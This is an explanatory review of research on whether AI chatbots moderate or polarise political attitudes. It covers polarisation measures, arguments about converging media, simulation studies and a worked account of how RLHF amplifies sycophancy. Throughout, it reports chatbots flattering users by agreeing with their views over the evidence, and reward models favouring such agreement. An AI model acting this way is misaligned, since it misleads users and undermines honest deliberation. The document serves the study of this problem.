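# Do AI chatbots moderate or polarise political attitudes? Deliberation, sycophancy and the evidence

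## The two predictions and how political attitudes are measured

People ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about politics, including what a party stands for, whether a proposed tax would work, and what to think about a war. Researchers disagree about whether these conversations bring citizens' political views closer together or push them further apart.

One prediction is that chatbots moderate political attitudes by encouraging deliberation, which means weighing reasons and evidence from several sides before settling on a view. A chatbot can set out the case for and against almost any policy on request, so its users should encounter arguments they had missed and move, on average, towards the people they disagree with. The opposite prediction is that chatbots polarise attitudes through sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, validate or mirror users more than the evidence or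 question warrants. If a chatbot gives conservative opinions to conservatives and progressive opinions to progressives, both groups should become more convinced of their views and move further apart.

Both predictions have a basis in how companies make chatbots. A company first trains a large language model, the program at a chatbot's core, to predict how text continues, using a vast collection of writing that includes arguments from many political camps. It then trains the model further on human judgements, so that the model produces answers people rate highly. This later stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, trace part of chatbots' sycophancy to RLHF, since it rewards answers that people find agreeable. Some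 chatbots also have memory, which carries information from a user's earlier conversations into later answers. A chatbot may then still have access to a remark the user made about gun control in March when the same user asks about taxes in June.

*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a six-month field experiment, contrasts the two mechanisms and also allows that chatbots may have no effect or affect only some attitudes. In the proposal, deliberation should reduce people's dislike of the opposing party, while sycophancy should increase polarisation or the extremity of attitudes. Both predictions could be right, because people could come to dislike each other less while their opinions drifted further apart. The findings therefore depend heavily on which of these a survey measures.

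### Issue polarisation: spread and party gap

The sociologists DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, defined polarisation by how extreme people's opinions are and how far apart they lie. Their definition leaves out which side is ahead. It also leaves out incivility, because how politely people argue doesn't show how much they disagree. They looked at how widely opinions spread, whether they cluster into two camps, whether a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinion on others, and whether opinions line up with group identities. Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2016), in *Disambiguation of social polarization concepts and measures*, later distinguished nine senses of the word, each with its own formula.

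Issue polarisation is how far apart people's policy positions lie. Two measures of it matter most for research on chatbots, and Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, used both. They asked Americans how strongly they opposed or supported policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 10. One proposal was that the government should give every adult $1,000 a month; another was that the United States should encourage new nuclear plants. For each proposal they calculated:

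- the standard deviation, which measures the spread of all the answers. To find it, take each person's distance from the average, square it, average the squares, and take the square root.
- the party gap, which is the difference between the average answer of Democrats and the average answer of Republicans, whichever is higher.

Suppose, for example, that two Democrats answer 2 and 4 on the nuclear proposal, and two Republicans answer 6 and 8. The average answer is 5. The distances from it are 3, 1, 1 and 3, and their squares average 5, so the standard deviation is the square root of 5, or about 2.24. The Democrats average 3 and the Republicans 7, so the party gap is 4.

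Now suppose all four people talk to a chatbot and change their answers. The table shows the result for several kinds of change, along with two rearrangements used below.

| What happens | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Standard deviation | Party gap | Average distance from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2, 4 | 6, 8 | 5 | 2.24 | 4 | 2 |
| Everyone moves up by 1 | 3, 5 | 7, 9 | 6 | 2.24 | 4 | 2 |
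| Everyone moves halfway to 5 | 3.5, 4.5 | 5.5, 6.5 | 5 | 1.12 | 2 | 1 |
| Everyone moves outward by 1 | 1, 3 | 7, 9 | 5 | 3.16 | 6 | 3 |
| Same answers, different party members | 2, 8 | 4, 6 | 5 | 2.24 | 0 | 2 |
| Everyone ends at 9 | 9, 9 | 9, 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Average support and issue polarisation can change independently. When everyone moves up by 1, all four people have changed their minds and average support for nuclear power has risen from 5 to 6, which might well matter at an election, but issue polarisation is the same as before. When everyone moves halfway to the middle, or outward by 1, the average stays at 5, but issue polarisation halves in the first case and grows by about half in the second. Anyone who looked only at the average would miss both changes.

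The party gap can also change while the spread stays the same. In the fifth row the four answers are the same as at the start, but each party now has one member on either side of the middle, so the gap disappears. Political scientists call the reverse change sorting. People with similar opinions gather in the same party, so the parties grow apart although the public as a whole is no more divided than before. Something like this seems to have happened in the United States. Baldassarri and Gelman (2007), in *Partisans without constraint*, noted that Americans' attitudes had become no more variable over two or three decades, while the electorate had become more partisan.

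People who have no opinion complicate these measurements. DiMaggio and colleagues left "don't know" answers out of their calculations, reasonably, because ignorance is not moderation. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses three large deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced material and discuss it in small groups. It also leaves out people without an opinion and warns that this may distort comparisons. The problem could be worse with chatbots, which people may consult because they have not made up their minds. Someone who answers "don't know" before a conversation and 8 after it can alter the measured spread even though nobody else has changed their answer.

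### Attitude extremity and attitude certainty

Attitude extremity is the distance between one person's position and the midpoint of the scale, whereas spread and party gap describe groups. On a scale from 0 to 10, a person at 2 and a person at 8 both have an extremity of 3. If an agreeable chatbot pushes each user further in the direction they already lean, extremity should rise, and in a group with people on both sides of the midpoint, issue polarisation will usually rise too. But extremity can also rise while issue polarisation falls. In the last row of the table, everyone has reached 9, so average extremity has doubled from 2 to 4 and issue polarisation has disappeared.

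Researchers calculate changes in extremity in different ways. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) used a scale from 0 to 100 and measured how far each person moved towards the end they already favoured. Somebody who goes from 60 to 70 counts as 10 points more polarised, and somebody who goes from 60 to 30 counts as 30 points less polarised. But the second person has crossed the midpoint and now stands 20 points from it instead of 10, so measured by distance from the midpoint, they have become more extreme. Kim and colleagues' score is sensible for detecting whether a conversation reinforces what people already think, but less suitable for finding out how many people hold extreme views afterwards.

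Attitude certainty is how confident a person is in their position. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), the psychologist Zakary Tormala called it a "subjective sense of confidence or conviction" about an opinion. A person at 5 may be quite sure that a compromise is right, while a person at 9 may admit to having barely thought about the matter. Surveys therefore measure certainty with a separate question. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) treated extremity and certainty as separate outcomes in the chatbot experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Participants first stated how much they supported gun control and then how certain they were of that view, according to Iyer (2025) in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*.

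The extra question matters because sycophancy could make people more certain without changing their positions. Someone at 8 who hears from a chatbot that their reasoning is excellent may stay at 8 but feel much surer. Every measure in the table would miss this change, although it could affect how they vote or whether they listen to the next person who disagrees. Tormala holds that certainty turns attitudes into action.

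### Affective polarisation

Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing party's supporters relative to one's own, and it can be greater or smaller than people's disagreements would suggest. The standard measure is the "feeling thermometer", as Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*. Survey respondents rate Democrats and Republicans, or the two parties, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers subtract each person's rating of the other party from their rating of their own. Someone who gives their own side 80 and the other side 30 scores 50. In the American National Election Study, a long-running survey, the average difference rose from 22.64 in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016, mostly because people grew colder towards the other party.

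Because the score is the difference between two ratings, it can fall even if people like their opponents no better. If the person in the example cools towards their own party and now rates it 70, the score drops to 40. Iyengar and colleagues report that American affective polarisation fell between 2012 and 2016 because people had cooled towards their own side. Any claim that a chatbot reduces affective polarisation should therefore be supported with both ratings.

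Other measures avoid some of the thermometer's weaknesses but have their own. Researchers have asked people whether they would be upset if their child married a supporter of the other party. By 2010, about a third of Democrats and half of Republicans said they would. But opposition falls sharply when the survey describes the future in-law as someone who hardly ever talks about politics, so part of it reflects a dislike of politics in general.

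Feelings and policy positions often move separately. Iyengar and colleagues point out that affective polarisation can grow while ideological divisions shrink. They cite the political scientist Lilliana Mason, who found that people whose party and ideology line up became more hostile to the other side without necessarily changing their positions. Affective polarisation can also fall without positions changing. Kim and colleagues had 1,983 American adults talk to a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them about a policy. Participants who met an opponent who agreed with them ended with a thermometer difference about five points lower than those who met an ally who agreed with them. The participants' own policy positions did not become detectably more or less extreme.

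The same participants also changed their estimates of where the two parties' supporters stood, and this effect was larger. Kim and colleagues call the gap between these estimates perceived issue polarisation. It needs a separate name because people can correct an exaggerated picture of the other side without the real gap between the parties narrowing.

Some studies rely on what people write instead of survey answers. Wang and colleagues examined millions of comments on Reddit, an online discussion site, from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They scored political slant by matching phrases to those that Democrats and Republicans use in Congress, and scored hostility and toxicity with language software. Slant became more polarised and hostility fell. The fall in hostility describes how people wrote and is weak evidence of how they felt. If a chatbot helped to write a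 comment, the politeness may have come from the chatbot. Wang and colleagues found a similar decline in comments that their software classed as human-written, which partly answers this objection, but somebody who would give the other party a 10 on the thermometer can still write a courteous comment.

### Persuasion, bias and polarisation

These measures make it easier to distinguish three claims that people often confuse: that chatbots can change minds, that they lean to one side, and that they move people's political attitudes closer together or further apart.

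There is good evidence that chatbots can change people's minds. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes research in which conversations with AI models influenced people's political opinions, most of all when the chatbot packed its arguments with information. But persuasion can moderate attitudes, polarise them or do neither. If everyone in the four-person group changes their mind, issue polarisation stays the same when all move up, halves when all move inward and grows when all move outward.

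A chatbot's bias is where its answers sit on the political spectrum. The news site Hvylya, citing the Financial Times, reports that the journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested the most popular chatbots against tens of thousands of real survey responses. Grok leaned towards the centre-right, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left, but he concluded that all of them nudge users towards more moderate views.

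A chatbot can shift average opinion to one side and still narrow the gap between the parties. Suppose that 0 is the left end of the scale and a centre-left chatbot draws each of the four people halfway towards 4. They finish at 3, 4, 5 and 6. The average moves left, from 5 to 4.5, and the party gap halves to 2. If the Republicans instead use a chatbot that draws them halfway towards 6, the four finish at 3, 4, 6 and 7. The gap is then 3, which is narrower than at the start but wider than if everyone had used the same chatbot. The arithmetic assumes that users follow a chatbot's lean, which a lean in its answers does not show.

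Whether conversations narrow or widen differences is a separate question that only measures of distance can answer. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, participants discussed policy proposals with ordinary chatbots, and average opinion shifted in much the same directions as it had in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. But the party gap did not shrink, and the standard deviation rose by about 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 10, though not by clearly more than among participants who had talked to a chatbot about travel.

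## The case that chatbots moderate

In early 2026 three writers argued that chatbots will bring people's political views closer together. The journalist Dylan Matthews argued in *Pro-social media* that large language models make people's pictures of reality more alike. The philosopher Dan Williams built on this argument in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", an essay of 3 March. On 28 March John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times reported a test that seemed to support both.

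### Converging and diverging media

Matthews sorts communication technologies into two kinds. A diverging technology gives people access to more varied accounts of the world than they had before, and their views of reality move apart. The printing press did this in sixteenth-century Europe. It let Protestants spread their ideas more widely than earlier heretics could, and it let readers compare texts and notice contradictions between them. Social media does it today because its algorithms select different material for each user.

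A converging technology has the opposite effect. Matthews's main example is American network television news from the 1950s to the 1990s. In the mid-1960s, 90 per cent of the televisions in use at dinner time were tuned to one of three newscasts. With so few competitors, no network gained much by standing out, and all three relied heavily on the same official sources.

Matthews thinks chatbots resemble the three networks. Companies train them on very similar text, and a chatbot behaves in much the same way for everyone until the user gives it context. He says that after an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, people on the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not and that the agent was not justified in using lethal force, which displeased many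 conservatives in the thread. Matthews says that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers to the same questions.

Williams focuses more on whose opinions gain influence. In a passage quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), he says that social media moved power from experts to the public, while language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". He calls this "technocratising", a word that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) credits him with coining. According to Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, he compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago. Lippmann wanted these bureaus to assemble facts by scientific methods and explain them to citizens and policymakers.

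The comparison with social media also explains why Williams expects chatbots to hurt populists. Hvylya's *Anti-social media* reports that he thinks social media helped populists mainly by showing voters that many other people shared their non-elite views and by making it easier to organise around them, and that fake news mattered much less. If so, a technology that mostly passes on expert opinion would work against populism even if it corrected no false stories.

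Burn-Murdoch also makes a commercial argument. Platforms such as TikTok reward sensational material, whereas AI companies compete to sell accurate tools and may be legally liable when a chatbot produces something harmful.

*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a critical essay on the political blog From Arse to Elbow, points out that Democrats and Republicans began to move apart in the 1970s, long before social media. That weakens the contrast between social media and chatbots, but chatbots could still narrow political differences that social media didn't cause.

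### Deliberation and shared-source convergence

The three writers' argument contains two mechanisms, and either could work without the other.

Chatbots can moderate views through deliberation within a conversation. For example, someone who thinks rent control is obviously good might ask a chatbot about it, read why many economists think it reduces the supply of housing, ask a follow-up question, and end up a little closer to the other side. A chatbot has some advantages over a human opponent. It will explain the same point repeatedly, and nobody else is watching, so the user can concede without embarrassment. Williams particularly emphasises this second advantage. Experts are "often biased, partisan, and simply annoying", he writes in a passage that From Arse to Elbow quotes, and their attempts to educate the public can seem condescending. Chatbots "deliver expert opinion without such status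 threats", so a voter may accept a correction from a chatbot that they would resent from a professor.

Shared-source convergence means that people's views draw closer because they consult a source that tells them all much the same thing, without anyone having to weigh arguments. A conservative and a progressive could each ask whether crime rose last year, receive the same figure and believe it. This requires each chatbot to give similar answers to everyone, and different chatbots to give similar answers to one another. Matthews expects this because of similar training data, and Burn-Murdoch because of competition over accuracy.

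Different evidence would count against each mechanism. If chatbots began telling conservatives one thing and progressives another, they would no longer be a shared source, but a conservative who heard good counterarguments could still deliberate. If people took answers on trust, they would not be deliberating, but their views could still converge.

The two mechanisms can also have different results. People who weigh the same arguments may still disagree afterwards, because they care about different things. A shared source draws everyone towards its own answers, including the mistaken ones. Matthews concedes that television did this. The networks gave Americans a common picture of events, but it was limited and slanted. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation in the American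 South.

Chatbots are more persuasive when they pack their arguments with information, which is some evidence that people respond to the kind of material deliberation depends on. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes experiments, published in *Science*, in which almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom talked to chatbots about more than 700 political issues. The most persuasive model shifted opponents of a position by 25 percentage points. But the researchers had told these chatbots to persuade, so participants heard only one side, and the more persuasive models were also less accurate. In Hewitt and colleagues' study of ordinary chatbots, opinions moved but the gap between the parties did not shrink.

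Both Matthews and Williams see sycophancy as the main threat to their argument. Matthews suspects that it becomes serious only for a minority of users, after they have given a chatbot a great deal of context, and he expects the cost of lawsuits to make companies train it away. He admits that he could be wrong about this. His case depends heavily on most people giving chatbots little context when they ask questions, which is less safe to assume now that chatbots can remember earlier conversations. Audits of real accounts can show whether memory changes their political answers.

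Williams accepts that sycophancy and personalisation "introduce genuine biases", but he still expects chatbots to be more reliable than most of the sources people would otherwise use. Whether he is right depends on which sources chatbots replace. People will probably hear more of what the other side hears if a mildly flattering chatbot replaces a partisan feed, but they may hear less if it replaces a public broadcaster.

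### Burn-Murdoch's simulated users

Burn-Murdoch tried to quantify the argument. He took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political views, and had each chatbot discuss each topic several times with simulated users, which were language models playing voters. Half of the simulated users came with no information about their political leanings, and half had personas modelled on real Americans' beliefs. He also used YouGov polling on which platforms partisans prefer, so that each chatbot would meet a realistic mix of users, Hvylya reports.

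The direction of the nudges depended on each chatbot's political lean. Grok moved most users to the right but drew conservative hardliners back towards the centre, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved most users slightly to the left but drew back those on the far left. The pattern held when the chatbot knew the user's politics. Burn-Murdoch wrote that conversations "still direct hardline partisans on both flanks away from extreme beliefs on average".

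A week later the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch attacked the method in UnHerd (2026). No human being changed their mind in this study, because no human being took part. According to Rosen-Birch, Burn-Murdoch did not even ask the simulated users for their opinions afterwards. He calculated them as a weighted average:

new opinion = 0.8 × old opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's reply

If that description is right, the formula produces much of the result. On a scale from 0 to 10, a user at 9 who receives a reply at 6 ends at 7.2 + 1.2 = 8.4, and a reply at 8.9 takes the same user to 8.98. Any reply less extreme than the user therefore counts as moderation, even if it agrees with nearly everything the user thinks. A user at 10 cannot become more extreme, because no reply can score above 10.

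The same thing happens to the gap between the parties. Suppose that Democrats average 3 and Republicans 7, a gap of 4.

| Chatbot's reply to Democrats | Chatbot's reply to Republicans | Democrats afterwards | Republicans afterwards | Party gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 4.4 |

The gap still narrows in the second row, where the chatbot tilts its answers towards each party. It doesn't change in the third, where the answers match each party's position exactly. The formula can show polarisation only when a chatbot's replies are further apart than the users were initially. Real people might react differently. Someone at 9 who reads a warm, approving reply at 8 could feel vindicated and move to 9.5, but the formula would put them at 8.8.

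Rosen-Birch also objects to the figure of 20 per cent. He says Burn-Murdoch justified it by citing the persuasion experiments in Science, which tested chatbots instructed to persuade and do not show that every user moves a fifth of the way towards whatever a chatbot says. The objection is sound, but it affects only the size of the result. With a weight of 5 per cent, the user at 9 who receives a reply at 6 ends at 8.85 instead of 8.4, which is still a move towards the centre. The result depends more on the assumption that people move towards the reply at all.

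Rosen-Birch is less fair on sycophancy. He accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring it completely, although Burn-Murdoch compared chatbots that knew a user's leanings with chatbots that did not. It would be fairer to call that comparison weak, because a persona supplied for a single test is a poor substitute for months of conversation with a real person, and because a good deal of sycophancy can count as moderation under the formula.

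From Arse to Elbow raises a separate problem with the scale. After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch on Bluesky, the blogger concluded that the source data was designed to accentuate differences between Democratic and Republican voters, and that its far-left position was essentially Barack Obama's. If so, some of the users whom GPT moved away from the far left held much the same views as a president who was elected twice. The blogger also wonders why the simulated public remained split into two camps after GPT's influence. The weighting would explain this, since people who keep 80 per cent of their old opinion will mostly stay in their old camp.

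The test is still useful as evidence about what chatbots write. On average, their replies to hardliners were less extreme than the hardliners' own views, and this held on both sides and when the chatbot knew whom it was talking to. Burn-Murdoch also found that chatbots almost never agree with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or about vaccines and autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population. These findings do not depend on the formula. They support the first step of shared-source convergence, that people with different politics hear similar things, but they do not show whether people believe what they hear. The test is even weaker evidence about deliberation, because a language model that changes its stated opinion may only be agreeing with the other model, as Rosen-Birch notes.

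### How similar the answers are

Shared-source convergence also requires rival chatbots to give similar answers, and a study of the 2026 Swedish election tests this more realistically than most. Researchers have often measured chatbots' politics with ideology questionnaires. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, argue that voters rarely ask a chatbot for its position and usually ask it to do something, such as write an essay or a blog post. They therefore combined 107 policy proposals from three popular online voter guides, including an aviation tax and a third legal gender, with 77 writing tasks derived from real users' requests. They worded each request in neutral, positive and negative versions, which made 24,717 prompts for each of six models and 148,302 texts in all.

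Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles across the issues. ChatGPT more often produced neutral or ambivalent text. Grok differed most, especially on migration, crime and gender. The centre-left Social Democrats were the closest of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties to all six models. But within each model, the differences between parties were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Bruinsma says in Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) that the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle" of Swedish politics.

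This supports Matthews up to a point. The four models with similar profiles come from companies in the United States, China and France, as one would expect if similar training data produced similar answers. But Grok, which agreed with its rivals about what a video from Minneapolis showed, differed from them on migration. Moa Johansson, one of the Swedish researchers, links this difference to Musk's stated wish to bring Grok closer to his own political views. Similar training data may lead chatbots to agree on questions of fact while still allowing companies to make them differ on questions of value. If so, convergence will be weakest on issues where people disagree about values, and weaker still if people choose chatbots that match their politics.

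Bruinsma and colleagues warn that a model can look neutral on a left–right scale and still write text that is pro-environmental on climate and tough on gang crime. A model's average position over 107 issues could therefore be moderate even if few of its individual answers were. They conclude that any preference depends on the issue and the task. That may be why Danish researchers, who used a different task, reached a less reassuring result. *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini tend to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for.

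The Swedish results also show how easily users can avoid moderate answers. When the researchers told the models to argue for or against a proposal, the models largely did so. A writing assistant ought to be able to do this, but it means a supporter and an opponent of nationalising schools can each ask for help with an article and get better arguments for what they already thought. The researchers also tested every request without any history of earlier conversations. Bruinsma says they plan to look at this next.

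The commercial argument also assumes that the market will provide accuracy. Bloomberg's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) quotes a version of this argument, which holds that a company like Meta optimises for engagement, making it hard to optimise for accuracy too, whereas businesses that pay for AI models expect accuracy as a minimum. But a voter who uses a free chatbot is a different customer from a bank that buys a model to process documents, and may well prefer pleasant answers to correct ones.

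The same news story, News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), reports a test in which researchers put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and for Grok the figure was almost 52 per cent. Biased answers from the first three chatbots leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right, which agrees with Burn-Murdoch's map. These errors undermine the claim that competition is already pushing chatbots towards the truth. They need not prevent convergence, since people can come to share a false belief as easily as a true one, but errors that differ between chatbots would lead their users to different beliefs.

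### What "moderate" means

People who call chatbots moderate may mean that their answers are balanced, that they follow expert opinion, or that they favour existing policy. These can conflict. On climate change, expert opinion lies well to one side of the public argument, so a chatbot that gave sceptics equal space would be balanced but misrepresent the experts. From Arse to Elbow accuses traditional media of doing this. Burn-Murdoch writes of "more moderate and expert-aligned stances" as though moderate stances were also expert-aligned, which is not true on many issues.

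A University of Waterloo study suggests that chatbots also favour existing policy. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested chatbots for status quo bias, the tendency to demand stronger reasons for changing something than for leaving it alone. In one dilemma, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 per cent, and the chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

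ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) tested six chatbots on 24 scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. It presented each scenario with the size of the trade-off set at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which gave 4,800 prompts per chatbot and 28,800 answers in all. On average, the chatbots recommended going ahead with a plan about 70 per cent of the time when it already existed and about 34 per cent when it was new. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2 per cent of the variation, so they seem to share this lean toward existing plans.

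The researchers also report an odds ratio of 7.5, which sounds much larger than "twice as often". A 70 per cent chance means odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33, and a 34 per cent chance means odds of 34 to 66, or 0.52, so the ratio between them is about 4.5. The reported ratio is higher, probably because it comes from a statistical model that compares answers to the same dilemma, which usually gives a larger figure than the overall averages do.

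Part of the pattern could simply reflect a tendency to answer "no". PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes earlier experiments in which language models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, but also leaned towards "no" even when the question was reworded so that "yes" was the equivalent answer. In the wind turbine example, "no" preserves the existing arrangement both times. This tendency cannot explain everything, however, because University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) reports that the chatbots said "yes" to 70 per cent of the plans already in place. The researchers also found no strong sign of a bias against change in chatbots' suggestions about recipes and home heating.

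A chatbot with this bias would tend to advise against a policy before a government adopts it and in favour of it a year later. This would draw its users towards whatever the current law is. The effect would look like moderation where the law is a compromise between the parties, but if a government has just forced through something that most voters oppose, it would draw people towards a position that few of them held.

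Whichever kind of moderation chatbots provide, issue polarisation would fall, because people who move towards any common point end up closer together. But the kind matters a great deal for whether this would be a good thing. From Arse to Elbow predicts that chatbots will push aside opinions outside a narrow centre, and adds that some of today's fringe opinions may turn out to be right. *AI Chatbots Are Making Everyone Sound the Same* (2026) summarises a broader worry from a group of computer scientists and psychologists, who argue that language models are reducing the diversity of people's reasoning and perspectives as well as their prose, and that groups may think less well as a result. This loss of diversity is mainly a risk of shared-source convergence, since people who have deliberated may still disagree and will have a better idea of why.

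## Why training on human approval produces agreement

People who expect chatbots to polarise political attitudes trace the sycophancy that worries Matthews and Williams to RLHF. This training rewards a chatbot for answers that people like, and people tend to like answers that agree with them.

### How approval becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a model that engineers have fine-tuned on examples of good answers so that it can hold a conversation. Raters see two answers to the same message and choose the one they prefer. Engineers use these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score called a reward. The company can then score millions of answers without asking a person about each one.

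A common way to turn choices into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that an answer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

chance that raters choose A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers, and e is about 2.718. Equal rewards give each answer a 50 per cent chance. If A's reward is higher by 1, its chance is about 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 3, about 95 per cent.

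The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the chatbot's starting behaviour, so the training maximises this total:

average reward − β × drift

To measure drift, take the answers that the trained chatbot gives, work out how many times likelier each has become, and average the logarithms of those numbers. (The technical name is Kullback–Leibler divergence.) The number β sets how heavily drift counts. The total is highest when every answer follows a simple rule, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

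new probability ∝ starting probability × e^(reward/β)

### How a slight preference grows

Suppose a user writes that rent control is a good idea, and the chatbot can either agree or disagree. The two answers are equally good in every other way, but raters choose the agreeing one 55 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing answer's reward is then higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If β is 0.1, the rule multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. A chatbot that started with even odds of agreeing would end with odds of 7.4 to 1, which means it would agree about 88 per cent of the time. These numbers are illustrative.

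Raters who prefer agreement only 55 per cent of the time can produce a chatbot that agrees 88 per cent of the time, because training maximises reward minus penalty rather than matching the raters' proportions. If the disagreeing answer has a reward of 0, reward minus penalty is 0.100 when the chatbot agrees half the time, 0.110 when it agrees 55 per cent of the time and 0.144 at 88 per cent. It falls to 0.131 if the chatbot always agrees, because the added penalty for drifting further is then larger than the added reward.

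How often the chatbot agrees after training depends on how often it agreed before training and on β. The table shows the results with the raters' preference fixed at 55 per cent.

| Chance of agreeing before training | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 12% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |

By the same arithmetic, training can also reduce agreement. If raters choose a correct answer over an agreeable but false one 60 per cent of the time, and β is again 0.1, the chance of giving the false answer falls from 50 per cent to less than 2 per cent. RLHF amplifies whatever raters prefer, and they often prefer the truth. Training probably produces more agreement on political opinions than on factual questions, because many political questions have no correct answer that could win over a rater, so tone and agreement will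 decide more of the comparisons.

### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this result. Let A be 1 when an answer agrees with the user and 0 when it does not. Then:

change in the chance of agreeing = Cov(A, e^(reward/β)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when agreeing answers tend to have higher values of e^(reward/β), and Z is the average of e^(reward/β) over all answers. Both are calculated from the chatbot's answers before RLHF. The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here, so 0.1 here is 10 in the paper. In the rent control example, dividing the covariance of 1.61 by a Z of 4.22 gives 0.38, which is the rise from 50 to 88 per cent.

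When optimisation is gentle, a chatbot learns to agree more if agreeing answers have a higher average reward. They can have a lower average reward even if raters prefer them in most comparisons. Suppose agreeing answers win 55 per cent of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but only 5 per cent of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the agreeing answer there is very poor. If the difference in reward is the log-odds of winning, its average is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94, or about −0.11, so gentle training would make the chatbot agree less. When optimisation is strong, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can outweigh all the others.

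The bias matters for polarisation mainly because it favours the user's own position, whichever side of a debate the user is on. Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user both when the user supports rent control and when the user opposes it. A company therefore cannot remove the bias by collecting equal amounts of data from left and right. A reward model trained on balanced data could still teach a chatbot to tell each side that it is correct.

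Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might prefer answers that agree with the user. Raters may find such answers more supportive, even if they do not share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and prefer answers that match it. If the second reason matters much, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the answers. The paper does not test this conjecture.

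Researchers tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. As the researchers generated more answers per prompt and kept only the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the prompts where corrections had the higher average reward.

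The reward models scored truthful answers higher on most prompts, which suggests that RLHF does not always teach flattery. Over the full set, however, a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before. All these questions had correct answers, so it is unclear how often reward models favour agreement on political issues such as rent control or immigration.

### Where sycophancy enters a model

Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2022 paper by Perez and others, showing that sycophancy tends to increase with a model's size and often becomes more pronounced after training on human preferences. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested, across four kinds of writing task. They also examined existing data on human preferences and found that people were more likely to choose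 an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause.

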